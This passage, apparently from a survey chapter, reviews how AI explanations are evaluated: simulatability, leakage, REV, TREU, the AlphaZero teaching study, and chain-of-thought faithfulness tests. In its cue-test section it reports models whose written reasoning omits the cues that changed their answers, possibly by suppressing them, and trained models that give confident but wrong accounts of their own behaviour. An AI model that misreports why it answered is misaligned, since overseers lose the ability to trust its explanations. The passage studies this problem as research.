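The raw gain is 29 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20. The adjustment reduces the influence of the leaking items, but they still make up half of the weighting, and their 35-point gain may come entirely from leakage. The adjustment also makes the score sensitive to the few non-leaking items. One more correct prediction among those 20 would raise the adjusted gain by 2.5 points, compared with about 0.6 for one among the 80 leaking items. On e-SNLI, roughly 3% of the items determine half of the score.

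Human explanations had an adjusted gain of 14.7 points on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. One model's results show why the adjustment is needed. Given that model's explanations, T5 predicted 92.3% of the model's answers to the CoS-E questions, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations. But the model's adjusted gain was −1.3, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

An explanation can also make predictions worse. For the question "When are people buying products more?", the correct answer was "economic boom", but the human explanation was "being able to use", which only repeats one of the wrong options. T5 answered correctly without this explanation but incorrectly with it.

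T5 is only a rough substitute for a human observer. Three of the researchers did the same prediction task on 600 cases, and the rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the gain. People were better than T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting a model's. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to the gain, but were higher when the explanation leaked the answer.

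### Predicting answers to new questions

Another way to deal with leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The observer needs the content of the explanation to predict this, because knowing that the first answer was "yes" isn't enough.

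In their experiments, a model answered a yes-or-no question that required several facts, and explained its answer. Language models then wrote ten related questions. People judged what answer the explanation implied for each new question, if any, and the researchers compared this with what the model actually answered. They calculated two scores:

- **Precision** is the share of the implied answers that the model actually gave. If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 83%.
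- **Generality** is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer. "All birds can fly" has implications for more varied questions than "eagles can fly".

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there.

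People's ratings of the explanations' plausibility were almost uncorrelated with precision (0.01). Disagreement among raters can't fully explain this, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour any easier to predict.

However, a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. Later studies have therefore measured accuracy with and without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then sees them again with the explanation added.

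Studies that make this comparison have had mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model's explanations improved other models' predictions of its answers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found gains for both people and models. A weaker model gained about 31 points on average and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted more answers correctly without help.

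Some of the gains Hong and Roth report may come from models guessing more often when they are given explanations. The models could answer that there wasn't enough information to make a prediction, and this apparently counted as wrong. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the five observer models that read them. After training to explain themselves, the Qwen models wrote explanations that helped the weak observers but misled the strong ones. These explanations made specific, confident and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks were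 different.

The results also depend on which new questions are asked. Hong and Roth changed "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car, and "Do all birds fly?" to ask about some birds. The weaker model usually gained most from explanations when a key word had changed, but the stronger model often gained most when a word like "all" became one like "some". An evaluator should therefore choose questions like those users will ask, and choose them before seeing the results.

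New questions can also reveal problems that don't show up on the original item. Suppose the program that answers "contradiction" whenever the word "yard" appears is paired with the explanation "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The explanation fits the program's answer on the original item. But if the premise is changed to "A white race dog runs on the grass behind his owner's house", an observer who relied on the explanation would expect a different label, while the program would still answer "contradiction".

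For tasks such as summarizing, observers can't be expected to predict the model's exact words, but an evaluator can still test their predictions about what the output will contain. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains, "the summary should include the key event". A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

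### Measuring what an explanation adds

"A white race dog on a track contradicts a white race dog in his yard" makes the label easy to predict but gives no reason for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) designed a score called REV to detect such empty explanations. They first turn the input and its answer into a plain statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two programs to produce the answer. One sees only the statement, while the other sees the statement and the explanation. The score compares the probabilities that they give to the answer:

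REV = log(probability with statement and explanation / probability with statement only)

Suppose the probability of "refrigerator" is 0.5 given only the statement. If adding "Mushrooms spoil more slowly in the cold" raises it to 0.9, REV is log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59 with natural logarithms. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.3 scores −0.51.

Human explanations had average REV scores of 0.79 for ECQA, 0.24 for CoS-E and 0.08 for e-SNLI. ECQA's higher score than CoS-E agrees with the audits of their background information. Empty statements also got low REV scores, as intended, but their leakage-adjusted gain was quite high. People who judged four sets of ECQA explanations, one written by humans and three by models, ranked the sets in the same order as their REV scores.

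Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute e-SNLI's low score to explanations that follow a template, such as "A implies B", but the method may also be partly responsible. For natural language inference, the plain statement is that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, which practically names the label. If the first program already gives the right label a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation can't score above 0.05. So the race-track explanation could get a very low score even though it adds a fact about the world.

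REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true or whether the answer is right. The false explanation "No yard is big enough for a dog to run in" could score well because it supports the label and adds something new. On commonsense questions, chains of thought from LaMDA, a Google model, had a higher average REV score than GPT-3's (0.99 versus 0.92), even though LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

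### Helping a model answer correctly

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, score human explanations by whether they help a model find the correct answer. They compare three accuracies:

- B, for a model that never receives explanations
- U, for the same model when it receives explanations only during the test
- T, for a model that receives explanations during both training and the test

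Their score, TREU, adds the two improvements over B:

TREU = (T − B) + (U − B)

The table gives their results for T5. ComVE is a dataset in which the model has to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. The last column, calculated from the same results, shows how many of the errors in B disappeared in T.

| Dataset | B | U | T | TREU | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
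| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.59 | 97% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.20 | 50% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.13 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.16 | 80% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.28 | 58% |

TREU ranked the datasets in the same order for BART, another language model. ECQA's first place agrees with human judgement. More surprisingly, both versions of CoS-E rank above e-SNLI, although Narang and colleagues' raters had been satisfied with far more of e-SNLI's explanations. Version 1.11 also ranks above version 1.0, which Hase and colleagues had chosen because its explanations were better.

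Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations can help a model even if people consider them poor. That is true of CoS-E, but that doesn't mean its explanations are better than e-SNLI's. T5 already got 90.7% on e-SNLI without explanations, so T − B could be at most 9.3 points. If we rank the datasets by the share of errors removed, e-SNLI comes second and CoS-E 1.11 last, which is much closer to what people thought.

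The other part of TREU, U − B, is negative for e-SNLI because T5 did badly when explanations appeared only in the test. This may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the quality of the explanations. The effect also depends on the model, since the explanations for e-SNLI's contradictions helped T5 (TREU of 0.09) but hurt BART (−0.27).

TREU doesn't control for leakage either. ECQA's explanations always start with the correct option, which could account for much of the rise to 98.9%. The annotators knew the answers when they wrote the explanations, and a model answering new questions won't have that information.

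Yao and colleagues also found that models trained with explanations but tested without them did worse than models that had never seen an explanation. The training had taught them to rely on explanations. To find out whether a learner has acquired a skill, an evaluator has to test the learner without the explanation.

### Teaching as a test

In this kind of test, the learner studies the explanation, then works on new cases without it. The test suits tacit skills particularly well because the teacher doesn't have to report how they do the task. The one-page sheet on chick sexing did well on a similar test, though that test used the original photographs rather than new cases.

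In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero. The program learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, but it can't explain its moves in words.

AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the positions in a sequence of moves that it preferred (z⁺) with those in a worse sequence (z⁻). They looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

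v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose one with the smallest total of absolute values, which makes most of the weights zero. They treated each such list as a concept, and found other positions where AlphaZero's preferred moves fitted it.

The next checks removed most of the candidates. Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so extra training alone didn't explain the improvement. The researchers also removed concepts that positions from human games could represent as well as positions from AlphaZero's games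 could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
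|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

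All four grandmasters improved, but the study is very small. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low, because with that mix of gains and losses the usual standard error across concepts would be at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

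The study also had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could have checked this by testing whether each improved just as much on the concepts only the others had studied.

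An evaluator testing a written explanation needs a different control. One group of newcomers should receive worked examples with the explanation, and another should receive only the examples. Both groups should then do new items without help. If every newcomer received the explanation, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the examples alone had caused the improvement.

Somebody also has to decide which answers count as correct. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's moves, which is reasonable because it plays chess better than people do. The race-dog item has no such authority. If newcomers who read its explanation choose "contradiction" more often on similar items, they have learned to match the dataset's labels. That helps keep annotation consistent, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

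### Useful for whom, and as what

An explanation can pass any of these tests without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose someone explains the "yard" program by writing, "It answers 'contradiction' when the hypothesis says the dog is at home." This would help an observer predict many of the program's answers, because sentences about dogs at home often mention yards. But it is a false account of the program's process, which doesn't use the concept of home, and it would give the wrong prediction for "The dog sleeps in his kitchen".

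The same caution applies to AlphaZero. Its concepts came from its internal numbers, so they are more closely connected to its process than a description based only on its moves would be. But a grandmaster who finds the right move may have understood the position in a completely different way. The grandmasters' improvement shows that the examples contained something a human could learn and use, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero chose its moves because of the concept.

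An explanation that helps one audience may not help another. A strong observer may already know what a weak one learns from it, and a false detail may mislead only an observer who would otherwise have been right. Kunz and colleagues found that even explanations people rate as poor can help a program. An evaluator should therefore test explanations on the people or programs that will use them, and report how well those users did without any explanation.

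## Testing whether an explanation reports how the answer was reached

A model's explanation can match a human one and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. A model that gives the dataset's own explanation of the race-dog item, word for word, may have compared the two places, reacted to the word "yard", or memorized the item from its training data. An exact match may even be a reason to suspect memorization.

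Human raters can't tell whether an explanation reports how the answer was reached, so researchers test it by changing the input, the reasoning text or the model itself. They then check whether the answer responds as the explanation implies.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how a model decides from whether the answer depends on the explanation. If a model explains itself after answering, it may describe its decision accurately, but the answer can't have depended on the explanation. An answer can also depend on a misleading explanation. If a cue in the prompt leads a model to write a one-sided argument and then follow it, the argument affects the answer, but a reader won't learn about the cue.

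### Changing the input

The best-known test adds a cue that points to a particular answer:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is neutral."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

On the race-dog item, a model might switch from "contradiction" to "neutral" and explain that a yard may contain a track. This explanation leaves out what changed the answer, but no reader could tell that from the explanation alone, since a careful annotator could give the same reason.

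Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that cues such as an expert's suggestion systematically swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

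Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The rate also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Testing only one kind of cue could therefore give a very high or very low rate, depending on the cue chosen.

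Deciding whether an explanation acknowledges a cue is also hard. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, some of the classifiers agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06).

The rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text is checked. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the influence of a cue and suppress it. But a keyword search can also count texts that mention the professor without treating the suggestion as a reason. Final answers also tend to be short, so they leave out much besides cues.

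Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out isn't the same as misreporting it. An explanation has to be selective, and "A yard may contain a track" could be a true report of part of the reasoning. In their own experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the cue that had changed the answer. They then generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue:

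chance = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the cued answer, c is how many of those mention the cue, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When the cue was the professor's suggestion and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It hardly rose with k when the cue was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

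These numbers are weak evidence for the conclusion, although the distinction is a good one. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A user normally reads one response, which would leave out the cue nine times out of ten. The experiment also produced more responses without making them longer, so it can't show that models omit cues for lack of space. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting only what the test establishes, which is that an explanation "left out a cause of the answer".

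The test also needs a control. Models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason, so some would have switched to the cued answer even without the cue. Repeating the question with an irrelevant sentence in place of the cue would show how often this happens.

If an explanation makes a definite claim about what would change the answer, an evaluator can test the claim directly, as Kamalov did by restoring patients' hidden test results. When a program checked the reports' claims and had the language models correct them, accuracy rose to 69% for the models with downloadable weights and 99.9% for a proprietary one. This makes the reports more reliable, but it isn't evidence that the language models understood the prediction program, because they had received the results of the check.

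### Changing the reasoning text

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, an experimenter can edit that reasoning and have the model answer again. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed four ways to do this. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Example for the race dog | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop after "The dog is on a race track." | The answer changes |
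| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | "Race tracks are usually in yards." | The answer changes |
| Replace the text with filler | "..." | The answer changes |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | "People rarely have race tracks at home." | The answer stays the same |

The result can be a yes or no, or the change in the probability of the original answer. If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.90 to 0.65 after a mistake, the score is 0.25.

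How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies widely. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning of four small models on four sets of questions. The answer changed in 16% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues point out that a fact deleted from the text is still stored in the model. A model that used the fact about race tracks may recall it again. For an easy item, such as the man who is asleep in one sentence and awake in the other, a good model will probably give the same answer however its text is changed, but "asleep and awake are opposites" may still describe how it reached that answer.

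A changed answer can also mislead. A model may go along with an inserted mistake because it tends to follow the text it is given, even if the original step played no part in its answer. Cutting a text off mid-sentence creates an unusual input, and the answer may change for that reason instead. The rewording test has the opposite weakness, because a model that completely ignores its reasoning text will pass.

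### Changing the model

To get around the problem of recalled facts, Tutek and colleagues removed information from the model itself. They first had a model answer each question with and without written reasoning, and kept the questions where the two answers matched. They then split the reasoning into sentences and, for each sentence, trained a copy of the model to make its content words less likely while trying to leave everything else unchanged, a method called unlearning. The altered copy then answered the question without writing reasoning.

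If y is the original answer and yᵢ is the answer after unlearning step i, the two measures are:

hard measure = 1 if yᵢ ≠ y for at least one step, otherwise 0

soft measure for step i = p(y) before unlearning − p(y) after unlearning step i

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80. Unlearning "The dog is white" lowers it to 0.79, and unlearning "Race tracks are not in yards" lowers it to 0.30, which makes "neutral" the most likely label. The soft measure is 0.01 for the first step and 0.50 for the second, so it shows which step mattered. The hard measure gives a single result for the whole text, which here is 1 because the most likely label changed.

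By the hard measure, between 22% and 71% of the reasoning texts were faithful, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did.

Tutek and colleagues treat these percentages as lower bounds, mainly because a model may have several sufficient reasons for its answer. In the sweatshirt and tank top example, a model might know both that people don't wear the two together and that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. If it writes down only one of these reasons and the experimenter removes that one, the other may still produce the same label. The test would then miss a written reason that could have been faithful. So underdetermined reasoning is a problem here even though nobody is comparing the model with a human. Removing both reasons together would help, but only if the experimenter knows about both.

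The percentages can also be too high. The last sentence of a reasoning text often just states the answer, so making that sentence less likely may change the answer without revealing anything about the reasons. Unlearning can also have unintended effects. The altered copies changed their answers to about 0.5% to 5% of other questions from the same dataset. If a copy has a 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, a text with five steps has a 14% chance of at least one such change (1 − 0.97⁵). Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound holds only if the changes come from removing the intended information. Unlearning true sentences on the same topic that the model hadn't written would be a useful control.

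A more basic limit is that the altered copy answers without reasoning. The test can show that the model's direct answer relies on the same information as its written reasoning. But it excludes every question on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, and these are the clearest cases of the text influencing the answer.

People's judgements of the steps predicted the results poorly. Ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated with the soft measure at only 0.15.

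### Models with preferences that researchers chose

All these tests would be easier to interpret if we knew how the model had actually decided. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this possible by training models to have known preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might like low ceilings and dislike natural light, for example. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

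The researchers then fitted weights to the models' new choices, much as others had done with people choosing homes and films. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. Finally, they trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' weights and the weights fitted to the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
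| Fitted weights and the reports of the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models' low scores show that common sense about condos wasn't enough to guess the weights. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations. So training on choices gave the models information about their own preferences that they could report.

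This isn't yet evidence that the models observed themselves deciding. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for introspection, and that learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe it. That is quite likely because the questions are about Macbeth. A model could learn "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact about a character, then use that fact both to choose and to report.

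One could test this by comparing GPT-4o's reports with both models' fitted weights, since both models saw the same examples but neither learned the weights exactly. If the reports match GPT-4o's own weights better than GPT-4o mini's, they contain something specific to GPT-4o. If they match both equally well, knowledge of the examples would be enough to explain them.

Training in reporting also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't chosen. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is encouraging because the skill would have little use if it worked only for artificial preferences. But the models may have improved partly by learning how to use the scale from −100 to 100. Their general ideas about what a character would want could also guide both their choices and their reports.

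Even a perfect report of the weights would describe a tendency across many choices, which different processes can produce. A model might add up a total for each condo and pick the higher one, or it might compare the condos one attribute at a time. The report "ceilings count twice as much as light" could be accurate in either case. It is still useful and testable, as long as nobody takes it for a list of steps.

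### When the process has no short description

Weights are easy to state, but a model can also reach an answer in a way that doesn't resemble any method people teach. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model added 36 and 59, and found routes that worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number between, say, 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

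When asked how it had added the numbers, the model gave the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A teacher would accept this explanation, and most people would write the same one. But the researchers found that the model had computed the sum differently. The model was trained on many people's explanations of addition, none of which describes its own internals.

This process can be described briefly, as the previous paragraphs show, but the model couldn't describe it, much as professional chick sexers couldn't state the rule that observers later wrote down. Some parts may be harder to describe. Saying that the model "estimated the size" doesn't explain how, and a full explanation might be a long list of numerical patterns that mean nothing to a reader.

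Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied a related problem in tasks where models have to find a rule from examples. In one task, MiniSCAN, a model sees 14 examples of translation into an artificial language and then translates a new phrase. Models that reasoned first got 16.65% of answers right. The researchers also tested separately whether the models could state the correct rule and whether they could apply it when given it. The models passed both tests on only 5.32% of items.

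Zheng and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right answer despite stating the wrong rule, because they also recognize patterns without putting them into words. As further evidence, they found that among correct answers, cases where the stated rule was wrong but the model could answer correctly without reasoning were 3.6 times as common as cases where the stated rule was right but the model's answer without reasoning was wrong.

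A wrong rule can still be a faithful explanation of how a model reached its answer. Suppose the true rule is "keep the largest number in the list", and a model states, "Keep the first number." For the list 9, 4, 2, both rules give 9, so the model may have used the wrong rule and still answered correctly. The list 4, 9, 2 would test this, because the stated rule gives 4. If the model answers 9, it didn't follow the rule it stated. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's answers with those the stated rule gives, whether or not the rule is correct.

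What would a faithful statement look like when the real process is complicated? The table compares four possible statements about adding 36 and 59.

| Statement | Is it faithful? | What is it good for? |
|---|---|---|
| "I added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens." | No | Checking that 95 is right |
| "My answers to sums like this are nearly always exact." | It is a true summary of behaviour but gives no process | Predicting the next answer |
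| "The last digits decided the final 5, and the approximate sizes decided the rest." | Yes, though it leaves out a lot | Predicting what a change to the numbers would affect |
| "I don't know how I got it." | Yes, if the model can't report the process | Warning readers not to expect a process |

The second statement is a fitted summary, a pattern that someone has found in many of the model's answers. It may be the best option when the process is too complicated to describe, but someone has to test it on new inputs, and it shouldn't be presented as a list of the steps the model took.

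The third statement is a list of influential factors, which an evaluator can test by changing each factor. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) scores such lists by comparing how much changing each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept matters. Faithful explanations should often cite concepts with large effects and rarely cite those with negligible ones. If changing the dog's location usually changes the label and changing its number almost never does, a model that keeps citing the number will score poorly. However, a factor list doesn't show how the factors combine. A model that compares the two places and a model that has memorized the pair of words could both accurately list "track" and "yard" as factors.

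An admission of not knowing is better than a confident false report, but a model could avoid every false claim about itself by always writing "I don't know." An evaluator should therefore report how often the model makes a claim about itself as well as how often those claims pass a test. The school method is still useful, as long as the model presents it as a way to check the answer.

### Whether the tests agree and whether they work

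*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no gold standard when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning, so the existing tests are only proxies. Agreement among these tests would be some reason to trust them.

Zaman and Srivastava gave two other tests to explanations that had failed the cue test. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Making Llama 3.2 3B unlearn a step of its reasoning changed the answer for at least half of the explanations they could test this way. The tests measure different things, so their results are compatible, although Zaman and Srivastava present them as conflicting. An explanation can leave out the professor's suggestion and still affect the answer.

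To check a test, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, if one model treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital, both should say no when asked whether Paris is. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful for the first model but not the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

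The table shows the share of pairs that each of four tests ranked correctly. Each test changes the reasoning text and measures how this affects the answer's probability.

| Test | Facts, Qwen2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Counting objects, Qwen2.5 7B | Counting objects, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
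| Inserting a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Rewording it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

On factual questions, the filler test was the best test with one model and the worst with the other, where it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher 72% of the time. The rewording test was more consistent but never much better than guessing. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance.

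Tests that gave only a yes or no scored far worse, near zero. These scores exaggerate the tests' weakness, because the tests usually returned the same result for both explanations and the scoring counted a tie as a failure. The low scores are still a good reason to measure changes in probability where possible.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava "edited" the models by putting false facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of having the models write them. For one of the four tasks, a check suggested that the edits often hadn't worked, so some of the explanations they counted as faithful may not have been. But even without that task, the results are a strong reason not to rely on a single test that nobody has validated on the model being tested.

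In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether training a model to do better on one test improves its scores on others. They generated several reasoning texts per question, then trained three small models to prefer those that scored well on a chosen test. For the four tests that change the reasoning text, scores on tests the models hadn't been trained on rose in 96 of 144 comparisons, when 72 would be expected if rises and falls were equally likely. But training on inserted mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its text may also become more sensitive to harmless ones. Training on the unlearning test carried over best, improving scores in 47 of 55 comparisons.

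These shared gains may not be gains in faithfulness. In one example, a model chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, but it wrote in its reasoning that spa trips might not improve health. After training, it wrote that spa trips involve rest and that rest is good for health. The new text justifies the answer better, but it may not be a more accurate report of how the model chose the spa trip. Sun and colleagues say they don't claim to have verified the tests themselves.

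Checking a new test against an old one has the same problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes several measures, including how uncertain the answer remains for someone who reads only the reasoning text. It checks them against an ordering based on what models put into words. If that ordering wrongly counts omissions as unfaithfulness, a measure that reproduces it will make the same mistake.

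### Training models to describe their internals

If models can't report their own processes, they may be able to learn to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model and then trained copies of it to describe the results. In one experiment, they removed part of the input, such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether the answer changed. The copy learned to predict whether it would, which is the information missing from many explanations in the cue test. In another, they replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a different input, and the copy learned to predict the effect on the output.

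They also trained models to describe internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the description "city names". Another language model then scored the trained models' descriptions of new features from 0 to 100, based on how closely they matched the reference descriptions.

| Who described the features of Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
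|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training | 40.1 |
| A program that copied the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training and help with matching the two models' internal activity | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, after training | 77.0 |

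Li and colleagues found that a trained model explained itself better than a much larger one did, and they conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But the earlier version of Llama explained the model just as well, and the larger model nearly caught up once it had help with matching. The advantage may therefore come from having a similar internal code, which a closely related model also has. The source of the advantage matters little to someone who only wants accurate descriptions.

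The model's descriptions of features can't be more trustworthy than the methods that supplied its training examples. The reference descriptions came from an automatic procedure, and a model that learns to imitate them will also learn their mistakes. Predictions about the effect of removing part of the input are safer, because anyone can remove that part and check the result.

For the race-dog item, a model with this training might report, "Without the word 'yard', I would have answered 'neutral'." An evaluator can test that claim in seconds, without annotators having to agree on the right reasoning.
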